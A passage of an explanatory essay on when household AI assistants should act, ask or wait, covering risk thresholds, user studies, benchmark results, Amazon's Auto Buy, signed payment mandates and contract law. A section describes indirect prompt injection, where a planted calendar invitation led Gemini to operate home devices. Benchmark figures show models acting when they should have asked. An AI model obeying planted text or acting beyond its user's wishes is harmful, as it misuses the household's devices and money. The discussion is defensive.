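| No undo | 9 | 0.90 | 0.978 |
| Undo always works in time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Maria notices half of the unwanted moves in time | 5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

An undo button that always works in time cuts the harm of an unwanted move from 9 to 1, the nuisance of using the button. If Maria notices only half of the unwanted moves in time, the average harm is 5. The bar for acting without asking then drops only from 0.978 to 0.96, a tenth of the drop she would get if she caught them all. Makers who use an undo button to justify automatic actions therefore need to know how often people notice mistakes in time.

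The harm of asking also depends on the moment. If a question would wake Maria at midnight, its harm might be 2, more than the whole benefit of moving the appointment, so it makes no sense to ask then, but the software could wait until breakfast. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) set out methods for weighing the harm of interrupting someone against the harm of delaying the message. Delay does almost no harm when the appointment is next week, but demand response can't wait that long.

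### When nobody answers

The calculation so far assumes that Maria replies. If she might not, the designer has to decide how the system should treat her silence, and can use the same arithmetic to do so.

Suppose a question and an objection notice are equally burdensome and equally likely to get a reply. The two designs then differ only when Maria doesn't reply, in which case the software moves the appointment under the objection model but not under the confirmation model. The objection model is therefore better exactly when moving the appointment without a reply is better than leaving it, which is the original condition, *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*). With a harm of 9, the software should treat silence as a yes only if it is more than 90% sure that Maria wants the change.

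An objection window makes it safer to act on a fairly strong guess, because the user has a chance to catch the exceptions, but it doesn't justify acting on a weak one. In practice, an objection notice also takes somewhat less effort than a question, since a user who agrees can ignore it. This helps if questions have become so frequent that people approve them without reading them.

The result depends on silence being uninformative. Maria's silence is good evidence that she agrees if she reads every notice within minutes, but it is no evidence if she is on a flight. Software that can read her calendar should be able to detect when she is flying.

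### What the formula leaves out

The formula works only if *p* is accurate, and software can overestimate it. Suppose the software reports 98% but is right only 90% of the time. In the example without undo, acting without asking then gains nothing on average, because the harm from the wrong actions cancels out the benefit from the right ones. Asking each time would have gained 0.7.

Maria would struggle to detect this kind of overconfidence. If the assistant changed one appointment a week, it would make about one mistake a year if it was right 98% of the time and about two if it was right 96% of the time. She couldn't reliably tell these rates apart after a year, even though they fall on either side of 0.978. A manufacturer could pool results from many homes, but a good average may hide households where the software does badly, such as those where someone has just moved in.

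Harm to other people is also easy to leave out. If a wrongly lowered thermostat causes Maria a harm of 1 and she can undo the change, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.8. Including a harm of 5 to Ruth in the back bedroom raises the threshold to about 0.967.

However, asking Maria would not have protected Ruth. If the thermostat had asked Maria at work whether to save energy because the house seemed empty, she might well have said yes. The formula depends on the person being asked knowing the answer. Here, it would have been more useful to ask in the hallway whether anyone was home.

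Asking aloud also has drawbacks. In *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020), Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues describe a speaker they built that could start conversations. They argue that an ill-timed spoken interruption is much more irritating than a phone alert, which people can ignore until it suits them. A question about a fertility clinic appointment could also reveal something private to guests. Their prototype moved and lit up before it spoke to give people a moment to prepare, and they designed it to stay quiet unless it could determine with confidence that the user was ready to listen.

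Finally, the formula gives a good outcome the same value whoever chose it. Many people would rather choose for themselves, even if the software would have chosen the same thing.

### How much initiative people want

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with a survey about household robots. Their 21 participants watched a video of a real robot doing chores, then read about four ways of controlling it. In the first, the robot followed the manufacturer's program and decided for itself when a job needed doing. In the second, it learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked by itself. In the third, a hired professional steered it remotely, and in the fourth, the user did. Participants rated how much in control they would feel in each case, from 1 to 5.

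In the researchers' statistical model, the feeling of control scored about 3.4 when the user steered the robot. It scored 2.5 when the robot worked on its own as the user had taught it, and 1.5 when it worked on its own using the manufacturer's program. Involving an outsider, whether as programmer or operator, reduced the feeling of control more than autonomy did.

Participants also ranked the four versions for particular tasks. They favoured the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. They overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, and they ranked the manufacturer's version last for these tasks. This fits the formula, in which greater harm raises the threshold for acting alone. The gap between 2.5 and 1.5 is harder to explain, because the formula has no term for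 who wrote the program. The gap suggests that people may tolerate a heating rule they wrote themselves better than a similar one generated by the manufacturer's software.

The evidence is thin, though. All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, all but three were women, and none used a robot. None of the four versions asked for permission before acting, so the survey doesn't test the confirmation model directly. Participants also imagined themselves as the robot's user. A mother-in-law living with a robot that someone else taught might feel no more in control than if the manufacturer had programmed it.

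*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that let users limit what it could do unprompted. SpotMe monitored the screen, the user's spoken thoughts, and mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, a language model processed the previous 30 seconds of activity and selected one of three options: stay silent, ask whether the user wanted help, or give help directly. If the user set the limit to "Ask", SpotMe could ask or stay silent but not help unprompted. Separate software checked the model's selection against the limit before SpotMe acted.

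Sixteen people used it for about 90 minutes while exploring a public website of statistics on fatal police use of force. They then chose the settings they would want on their own computers.

| Ceiling | Participants | A reason one of them gave |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | 7 | Approving each offer of help could become tedious |
| Ask | 4 | Wanted to continue thinking independently |
| Silence | 2 | Preferred to ask for help when needed |
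| Depends on the situation | 3 | More help with unfamiliar topics, less with familiar ones |

No single ceiling would have suited even this small group. People who chose Assist didn't want constant help, and one said he would switch to Ask if SpotMe kept "pinging" him. A participant who chose Silence still wanted a warning if she was badly misreading the data, a sensible exception that the setting did not allow.

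Nine of the sixteen let SpotMe keep watching, listening and tracking the mouse and keyboard, but four of those nine let it go no further than Ask or Silence, so their permission to observe did not include permission to act. A home system that combines these permissions in one setting can't serve someone who wants the thermostat to detect which rooms are occupied but not change the temperature.

These results may not fully apply to a home. SpotMe's "direct help" was an on-screen message, such as a correction of a misread percentage, which participants could ignore. People might well choose lower ceilings at home, where they couldn't ignore a cold bedroom or a cancelled appointment. Every session also began with the ceiling at Assist, which may have led some participants to keep it there. Finally, each participant set a ceiling only for themselves, while in Maria's house one setting would apply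 to three people.

An earlier stage of the project gives a rough idea of how good unprompted guesses are. A researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 other people, watching their screens and listening to them, and offered help 70 times without being asked. Participants accepted 38 of the offers (54%), though some of the other 32 may have been useful but badly timed. In the illustrative example, a guess with a 54% chance of being right would justify asking the user, but not acting without asking, even if undo always worked. A thermostat with a hallway sensor has much less information than a person who can see and hear the user.

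Software could try to learn when to interrupt, but people may not prefer the result. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) found that participants considered an assistant that adapted its interruptions a poorer conversation partner than one that didn't, and its way of interrupting less appropriate, partly because it seemed inconsistent. The hypothesis had been that people would judge the adaptive assistant as better timed and more appropriate.

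Applying the threshold formula literally would make the assistant hard to predict. If it recalculated *p* for every appointment, it would ask Maria before moving her dentist appointment on Monday, then move her hairdresser appointment on Tuesday without telling her, and she wouldn't know why. With a fixed rule for each type of action, the assistant would sometimes ask unnecessarily, but Maria could learn the rule and rely on it.

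### Testing whether a model knows when to ask

Language models complicate the choice because the same model often both interprets a request and determines whether it is clear enough to carry out. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test developed by the appliance maker Midea with several universities, examines this in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Of its 1,100 tasks, 150 start from an ambiguous request. If someone says "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", the assistant should ask for how long. "The dining room feels like a steamer" may call for a question or for cooling, depending on which devices are there and what they are doing.

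The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In the direct version, a model received a full description of the home and had to respond in a single step. In the interactive version, it started with a list of rooms and devices and could look up their state before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, succeeding in 85.2% of tasks in the interactive version and 83.5% in the direct one.

Looking things up helped most with ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of them correctly in the direct version and 91.3% in the interactive one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 72.7% to 92.0%. Checking a device's state requires nothing from the user, so an assistant should do that before it asks or acts. Checking works less well in complex homes. DeepSeek V3.2's interactive score on ambiguous requests fell from 98.7% in the simplest homes to 63.3% in the most complex one.

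For four models, the researchers also counted how often a model in the direct version acted when it should have asked, and the reverse.

| Model | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 85 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest mistakes of this kind, 60 in all, but most of them were actions it should have checked first. GPT-5.4 made 85, mostly unnecessary questions. The benchmark counts either mistake as one failed task. If the harm is 9 for an unwanted action and 0.2 for a question, as in the appointment example, GPT-5.4's mistakes would do the least harm of the four models' and Claude's the most. The order could change if most of the wrong actions were as harmless as setting a light to the wrong brightness, so a benchmark for home assistants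 ought to weight mistakes by how much they harm the household.

The paper attributes DeepSeek's errors in the direct version partly to a tendency to act on too little information. Its counts suggest the opposite tendency, since DeepSeek asked unnecessarily more than three times as often as it acted too soon.

All four models have newer successors, so the scores probably understate what current assistants can do. A more lasting limitation is that every task begins with a request. Deciding whether "I am going to rest for a while" calls for light music is easier than deciding whether an old woman is at home when nobody is speaking. The benchmark's automation tasks are closer to unrequested action because the model sets up a rule that runs later. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 64.0% of these tasks right in the interactive version. A mistake in a rule repeats every time the rule runs, so a model should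 read the finished rule back to the user before saving it.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

An assistant that manages a calendar has to read text that other people wrote. Anyone who knows Maria's email address can send her an invitation, and a language model may treat a sentence in that invitation as a command. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. In 2025, researchers showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home when the user had only asked about the calendar. Google added further defences, including asking the user to confirm certain sensitive actions.

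The threshold formula doesn't protect against such an attack because it relies on the software's estimate of what the user wants, and whoever wrote the invitation can influence that estimate. A planted sentence that makes an action look like Maria's own request could push *p* close to 1. The software should therefore ask about any action that originated in a message from outside, even when its confidence is high. The confirmation has to come from software that the language model can't bypass, just as SpotMe's ceiling applied regardless of its model's output.

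A confirmation of this kind works well against obviously wrong actions. If Maria asks about her week and her phone displays "Open the living-room shutters?", she will probably refuse and may suspect that something is wrong. But the question has to describe the command that the system is about to send. If the language model writes the description, the planted text may influence it too, and Maria would say yes to "Finish updating your calendar?"

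The system also needs to avoid mistaking stray speech for approval. LookOut accepted "yes", "yeah", "sure" and "do it", which was pleasant for one person at a desk. In a living room with a television on and three people talking, a stray "sure" could approve an action nobody had considered. Tapping a screen that displays the action is safer, at least for actions that open or unlock something or spend money.

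Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent harm that happens before the question or when no question is asked. An assistant that reads out a false appointment time has already misled Maria, and she might then approve a change she would otherwise have refused. The assistant also takes actions its maker considers harmless without asking, although several of them together may reveal when the house is empty. People who are used to approving requests may also approve one that an attacker has planted. A few actions are better blocked outright, as Google does with unlocking doors, because no one can then approve them by mistake.

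The objection model is even weaker against planted instructions, because an attacker who can choose when they run will choose a time when nobody is awake to object, such as three in the morning.

### Rules for one calendar

For Maria's calendar, a designer could set a fixed rule for each type of action, based on how much harm a wrong guess would do and to whom.

| Action | If the guess is wrong | Suitable design |
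|---|---|---|
| Look for free times | Nothing changes | Act alone |
| Add a tentative entry that only Maria can see | She deletes it | Act alone |
| Move her weekly lunch with Tom by half an hour | Both are mildly annoyed | Objection, with notice to both |
| Change the dental appointment | The office gives the old slot away | Confirmation |
| Act on an instruction found inside an invitation | Anything the sender chose | Confirmation that names the sender and the exact action, or a block |

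The assistant can use the objection model for the lunch only if Maria and Tom nearly always accept such changes. If they refuse one in three, it should ask first.

These rules would have changed Maria's evening very little. At eight, the assistant would have found a free time on Tuesday, entered it as tentative and saved the question for a moment when she wasn't working. She might not have wanted to answer yes or no. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, propose letting people defer, reject or modify whatever an agent suggests. They developed the proposal in a project with LG Electronics and have not yet tested it, but it suits appointments well. The assistant learns more from "Tuesday, but after five" than from a refusal, and the dentist keeps the Thursday slot open in the meantime.

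## Purchases: who is bound and who can object

Maria can fix a wrongly moved appointment with a phone call, but if her assistant buys the wrong thing, she may owe money to a shop that couldn't have known nobody wanted it. Unlike heating, purchases therefore raise the legal question of whether she has a contract for something she never chose.

### A target price and a tick box

Amazon's Auto Buy is the clearest current example of software that spends a customer's money later without asking again. It is offered through Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which was called Rufus until May 13, 2026. Amazon still listed auto-buying among the assistant's features in November 2026.

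The customer opens a product page in the app and types a request such as "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". The assistant asks her to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy", according to a test reported in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*. The software then checks the price "frequently", according to Amazon, or every 30 minutes, according to the launch announcement that Modern Retail cites. When the price reaches the target, the software places the order using her default payment method and delivery address and notifies her. She then has 24 hours to cancel free of charge. If the price doesn't reach the target within six months, the request expires.

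Volvoikar (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* that only Prime members can use Auto Buy, and only for goods that ship from Amazon's warehouses. EcomCrew, a trade site for online sellers, adds that each request covers one unit and that a customer can have only one active request per item.

This standing permission is much more precise than the Texas thermostat terms because it fixes the product, the quantity and the price. But Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* warns that coupons don't work with Auto Buy and that customers should allow for sales tax and delivery charges, so a request for "$75 or less" could lead to a charge of more than $75.

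The bigger weakness is how long the permission lasts. With a check every half hour, ticking the box once can lead to about 8,760 price checks over six months, and nobody asks the customer in between whether she still wants the headphones. If one in ten of the customers still interested lost interest each month, only 53% would still want the item after six months (0.9 to the sixth power). The discount may also come late, since shops cut the price of garden tools when the gardening season ends, which is when many customers stop wanting them. Modern Retail mentions the risk that a shopper put garden tools on watch months ago and forgot about them. A reminder after two or three months would catch many of these cases and require only one extra message.

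Auto Buy notifies the customer at setup and again after the order, but not just before it, so the software acts alone when it buys. Delivery follows the objection model, so the goods ship unless she objects, even if she never reads the notice. Engadget notes that Amazon's price alerts don't reach people who have turned off the app's notifications. Purchase notices presumably don't reach them either, unless Amazon also sends an email.

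In Maria's house, the notice would go to Maria. If her default card belongs to a joint account, Tom would be paying for headphones he didn't know about. He might find out from the parcel or the bank statement, but by then the 24 hours to cancel would probably be over, and he would have needed her login anyway.

Amazon says that Auto Buy customers save 20% on average per purchase. Some saving is expected because the feature waits for a price the customer has set, and the figure doesn't subtract what people spent on things they no longer wanted. A price alert would get them the same discount if they responded in time. In one of Amazon's examples, an Echo announces that a laptop has reached its target price, and the customer tells Alexa to buy it. This confirmation model suits a laptop well. The automatic version is mainly useful for offers that may be gone within the hour.

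### An assistant that picks the brand

With Auto Buy, the customer chooses the product, and the software buys it when the price is right. Alexa for Shopping also has Scheduled Actions, which let customers ask for healthy snacks for the children every month or fresh supplies of detergent. The assistant researches the products and can add them to the cart, but customers review the order and check out themselves. "Order my usual coffee" also adds the coffee to the cart. When customers reorder by text message, the assistant buys only after they approve, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon's new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays*. Customers in Germany and Austria also complete recurring purchases themselves, as mobiFlip's *Alexa für Shopping* reports.

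So Amazon sensibly gives the software less freedom to complete a purchase when it has more freedom to choose the product. The detergent order in Maria's house, which software placed based on a habit, therefore goes further than these features do. Amazon's closest equivalent is Subscribe & Save, an ordinary subscription that ships on a schedule whether or not the household has run out, which is why Volvoikar prefers the cart.

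Scheduled Actions can also include conditions. Amazon's example is to add a sunscreen to the cart if it drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. Such a condition would prevent some duplicates, but not Tom's, because he bought his detergent in a shop.

When the assistant chooses the product, its maker has a conflict of interest, because Amazon earns money from the sale. Volvoikar notes that the assistant includes sponsored products in its recommendations, though Amazon says they will appear only where they are relevant. EcomCrew puts the assistant's contribution in 2025 at nearly $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales", meaning sales that would not have happened without it. Customers may be glad of those purchases, but a household that wants to spend less on cleaning products would judge an assistant by a different number. (Amazon also says that customers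 who use the assistant are over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. People who ask whether a blender can crush ice were presumably closer to buying a blender in the first place.)

Modern Retail reports that sellers are adding conversational language to their product listings to make the assistant more likely to recommend them. Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online merchants, told the publication that Auto Buy "feels a bit like handing the casino your credit card". He added that anything that makes checkout easier benefits Amazon and the sellers.

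Auto Buy avoids most of the conflict over which product to buy, but it creates a smaller conflict over the price. A customer who asks for a T-shirt at $15 or less has told Amazon the most she is willing to pay. Nobody has shown that Amazon uses these targets to set prices. Even so, the software buys at the first price that qualifies, so if the shirt drops to $15 and then to $12 the next day, she pays $15.

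Other occupants can influence the recommendations without knowing it. Amazon says that what customers tell Alexa on an Echo informs their shopping, and its *About Alexa for Shopping* explains that Alexa keeps this context for the logged-in profile. If Ruth talks to the kitchen speaker about her sore knees while it is using Maria's profile, Maria may start seeing knee supports.

### What a signed mandate proves

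A shop that receives an order from software needs to know whether a customer authorised it. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human is present at checkout. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases where no human is present, and has donated it to the Alliance (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

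AP2 relies on *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed authorisations. Others can check whose key signed a mandate and whether the text has changed since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of the basket, so an agent can't get approval for one bag of coffee and use it to pay for twelve.

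If Maria is present, she sees the finished basket and approves it on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. Her signature then covers exactly that purchase.

If Maria will be absent, she signs *open* mandates beforehand, which set her limits and identify the agent that may act within them. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends her open ones as proof of its authority. The shop has to check the basket against each of her limits, and the payment companies do the same for the payment. According to the payments company Eco, the limits can cover the shops and items allowed, the budget, the amount and date of a payment, the payment methods, and how often the agent may buy. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, so six months would be long by its standards.

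Like Google's block on unlocking doors, these limits apply regardless of what the agent's language model outputs. If Maria has signed an authorization for one bag of coffee at up to €12, the shop has to reject an order for twelve bags.

A valid signature is much weaker evidence of what she understood. The shopping agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of what she wants. For example, she might say "get the usual coffee" and the agent might draft a permission to spend up to €150 on coffee within a month. If she signs without reading closely, an order for twelve bags will pass every later check. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for getting her informed consent but does not specify what the screen must show her.

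*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) criticises AP2 and a similar protocol from OpenAI and Stripe for not specifying what evidence people need in order to approve a delegated purchase, or which changes they need to hear about. The paper also cites a security analysis by Debi and colleagues, who found that planted instructions can manipulate the agent's reasoning before anyone signs, in which case the cryptography correctly verifies the wrong mandate.

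The protocol's earlier version had an Intent Mandate for the user's instruction and a Cart Mandate for the purchase. As *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains, the agent could generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly met the conditions in the Intent Mandate. AP2's documentation described the user's signature on a Cart Mandate as "non-repudiable proof of their intent", which claims too much. The signature is good evidence that somebody with access to Maria's key approved a certain text, but that could have been Tom using her unlocked phone, or Maria tapping to clear the screen. Version 0.2 more carefully treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, and if Maria was absent, she saw the limits but not the coffee.

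### Who has to pay

AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute, but others resolve it. In contract law, the usual starting point is that people who use software to buy things are bound by the purchases it makes.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations body that drafts model laws for international trade, puts this into a form that countries can adopt. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) reprints the main articles. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone doesn't shift it to anyone else.

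Shops need a rule like this, since they could hardly accept orders from software if customers could refuse to honour any order they hadn't expected. Article 8 of the Model Law also offers legislators an optional exception, which prevents the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. A shop that has sold Maria one bag a month for two years might be expected to question an order for twelve, but a shop she has never used before has no reason to.

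The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* are more protective of the buyer. The Institute is an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law. Its Fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025), but legislators do not have to follow them. Article 6 provides for confirmation, objection or an opt-out. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and warnings, so they are relevant to an assistant that recommends sponsored detergent. Article 22 limits attribution when the assistant departs from the consumer's reasonable expectations.

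Tang objects that the rules are unfair to traders. A coffee roaster would understandably agree, since it receives a valid order with a valid signature for twelve bags, an unremarkable quantity, and has no control over Maria's assistant. But Maria can't inspect the assistant's software either, while the company that supplies it can. The Model Rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so in principle the loss could end up with the company best able to prevent the mistake. That is fairer than leaving it with Maria or the roaster, but only if the roaster can recover its money without much trouble, and few businesses would pursue a technology company over €120.

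Staudenmayer objects that the rules are too rigid. A household might use one assistant to buy detergent, a holiday and a second-hand car, and the threshold for acting alone should differ for each. The Model Rules do let designers choose between confirmation, objection and opt-out to some extent, and the Institute says that it has scaled the obligations to the size of the business. But business size is a poor guide to risk, because a small company's assistant can empty a bank account just as a large company's can. Requiring confirmation above a certain sum, and allowing an objection model below it, would address Staudenmayer's objection more directly.

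### Twelve bags of coffee

Whether Maria has to pay may depend on what counts as an unexpected outcome, and lawyers have no agreed definition. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three in their draft contract terms of May 2026, which the European Law Institute has not adopted. The draft is for contracts between businesses, and they say that consumer terms would need adjusting, partly because of the law on unfair terms. The project runs until March 2027 and is also to cover consumer contracts, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Although the three definitions were drafted for businesses, they are worth trying out on a household.

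Suppose Maria tells her assistant to reorder coffee. For two years she has bought one bag a month at €10. The assistant finds that a case of twelve costs less per bag and buys the case. Her agreement with the shop allows assistants to order groceries and sets no limit on quantity, and she hasn't set one in the assistant either.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Are the twelve bags unexpected? | What could change the answer |
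|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract (A) | No, coffee is a grocery and the contract has no quantity limit | A limit in the contract |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect in that instance (B) | Probably, after two years of single bags | A similar bulk order last Christmas |
| Deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set (C) | Arguable, since "reorder" may or may not include the quantity | A limit in the assistant's settings |

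Definition A is the most predictable, but the shop normally writes the terms of a consumer contract, so Maria would have only as much protection as the shop chose to give her.

Definition C favours people who set limits carefully, and it works only if the assistant lets them set limits, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge. It would also lead to odd arguments, because most people take "reorder" to mean the same product in the same quantity, while a program may read it as naming a product without specifying a quantity.

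For a household, definition B comes closest to what people ordinarily call unexpected. It is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what "the parties" could reasonably expect. A shop that regularly sells cases of twelve may find nothing odd about another such order. Maria's order history would be a fair standard where the shop has it, and using it would lead to much the same result as the optional rule in the Model Law.

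The cause of the mistake may matter too. The broadest reading of "unexpected outcomes" that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe includes malfunctions, errors of any kind and interference by third parties. The narrowest includes only surprises that come from the system's ability to learn and that no defect or error can explain. If the assistant had bought the case because of a deceptive sentence hidden in a product listing, the narrowest reading would exclude the purchase.

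Even when an outcome is unexpected, the draft doesn't always release the buyer. It has four versions of the term on attribution. In the first, the buyer is not bound. The second lets her object promptly, but both parties then review the order and may decide to release her, so she apparently needs the shop's agreement. The third releases her but requires prompt notice, and lets her keep the coffee if she likes the price. The fourth has the same notice requirement and adds that a buyer who misses it remains bound. If Maria were on holiday when the order went through, the fourth version could cost her €120 minus the case discount.

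A limit of two bags, in the assistant's settings or in a signed mandate, would have prevented the dispute. Amazon's limits would probably have prevented it too, because a request for the usual coffee only adds it to the cart and an Auto Buy request covers a single unit.

### The ways out that exist now

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by every state except New York, confirms that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they were doing. The Act also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose Maria types 12 instead of 1 when ordering coffee, and the shop's software gives her no chance to notice or correct the error. She can cancel the order if she tells the shop promptly on learning of the error, takes reasonable steps to return the coffee, and hasn't used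 or benefited from it. The shop can't exclude this right in its terms.

But the error has to be Maria's. If her own assistant decided on twelve bags, the rule doesn't apply, and she has to rely on the general law of mistake. The rule might not help her even if she used the shop's assistant, because she gave a correct instruction and the software misjudged it. It would also do little for Auto Buy customers, who get a chance to correct the price before they tick the box. Since the United States has no general right to return online purchases after a change of mind, many buyers depend on the shop's returns policy.

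Consumers in the EU have a much simpler remedy. They can withdraw from most distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, so Maria wouldn't have to prove that anything was unexpected. For goods, the period starts when they arrive. An unread notice therefore matters much less than with Auto Buy's 24 hours, because a case of coffee on the doorstep is hard to overlook, even for people who can't open Maria's email. Tom could tell her about it, though only Maria, as the buyer, could withdraw. She might have to pay the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites or apps.

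The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, goods made to the customer's specifications, or sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for hygiene reasons once opened. It also excludes restaurant meals, hotel rooms and rental cars booked for a particular date. An assistant that orders fish or books a weekend away therefore needs a better reason to skip confirmation than one that orders sealed coffee. Even where the right applies, a refund compensates Maria but doesn't undo all the effects of the order.

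Before the contract exists, an EU trader must also make sure that a consumer who orders online explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the order involves a button, its label has to make this obligation clear. Otherwise the consumer isn't bound. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that this applies even if payment depends on a later condition, and a target price would seem to be such a condition. It is less clear what counts as the consumer's acknowledgement when an agent presses the button. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (December 2023) examined how well the main consumer directives work when software concludes the contract, and recommended clarifications and additions.

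The Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission's planned reform of consumer law for online services, might eventually provide some of them. When the think tank CERRE published *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) in February of that year, the Commission was due to propose the act in the last quarter. The paper recommends filling gaps and simplifying the existing rules. It concentrates on general concepts of consumer law, digital contracts and subscriptions, the protection of minors, addictive design, and personalisation. Assistants that buy things could come under contracts or personalisation, but they aren't a separate topic. Any proposal would also need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so for now Maria's best protection against twelve bags is still the 14 days.

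## Reversing an action and its effects

Maria can return the twelve bags of coffee and get most of her money back. Ruth can turn up her heating more easily than Maria can return a parcel, but that doesn't undo the evening she spent in a cold bedroom. The reassurance that "you can always change it back" is fair for the coffee but much less true of the heating.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

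An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is *compensable* if nobody can undo it, but a second action, such as a refund, can offset it. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally defines these classes for language-model agents. A reversible action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if neither had happened. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world into a state acceptable given what the user now wants. An action is irreversible if no such compensation exists or if it requires too many resources.

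They add a class for actions that don't change the world, such as reading a thermometer, and call these "idempotent". The name is unfortunate, because their formula requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 17 degrees meets that condition even though it changes the temperature and leaves Ruth cold.

Suppose the user changes her mind after the agent has acted. Zhai and colleagues show that she usually loses little if the action can be reversed, that she always loses something if it can only be compensated for, and that an irreversible action which conflicts with her new wishes makes it impossible to satisfy them fully. The result follows mostly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable model can't reduce these losses once the agent has acted. The designer has to give the agent different actions, such as a booking with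 free cancellation, or have it leave the irreversible step until last.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five levels, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their additional level, R3, covers actions that are hard to recover from because recovery takes another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work. They also set three requirements for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.

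The two papers disagree about sent messages. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may have read it. Each classification fits some messages. A correction can fix a message that gave the wrong time for dinner, but it doesn't help Maria if her assistant has told her employer about a clinic appointment.

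Most household actions are similarly hard to classify without knowing the circumstances.

| Action | Usual class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp dimmed | Reversible | Someone trips on the stairs in the meantime |
| Blinds lowered | Reversible | The software didn't save how far open they were |
| Tentative entry added to Maria's calendar | Reversible | A colleague sees it and picks another time |
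| Heating target lowered | Reversible as a setting | Somebody was cold for hours |
| Front door opened | Reversible as a position | The cat gets out, or a stranger gets in |
| Dental appointment cancelled | Compensable | The next free slot is in three months |
| Detergent ordered | Compensable | The shop doesn't take returns |
| Freezer switched off | Compensable, by replacing the food | Someone notices within minutes, or it held medicine |
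| Hot wash started | Compensable, by replacing what shrinks | The jumper was a keepsake |
| Message sent | Compensable if it only contained a mistake | It disclosed something private |
| Camera recording deleted | Irreversible | Somebody has a copy |
| Speaker announces that Tom's birthday present has arrived | Irreversible | Tom was out |

An action's class is a poor measure of its harm. The irreversible announcement only spoils a surprise for Tom, while the cancelled appointment, which is compensable, could mean three months of toothache. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity as a separate question. The class can also change by the hour, as it does for the freezer, so a manufacturer's fixed label for "switch off" won't stay accurate.

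Even specialists find the sorting difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 software tools that agents can use, and Sufi then rated 148 of them while seeing an AI's suggestions. His ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Parts of the scheme also suit homes poorly. It puts physical changes under R3, which requires an agent to ask every time. Taken literally, this means an assistant would need permission to dim a lamp.

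### Override and undo

A person can override an action while it is in force or undo it afterwards. With a lamp, the two hardly differ, because touching the switch makes the room bright again. For other actions, only one may be possible. A user can often cancel an order, for instance, but has no time to override it while it is being placed. Someone can stop a sprinkler halfway through its cycle, but the washing on the line is already wet.

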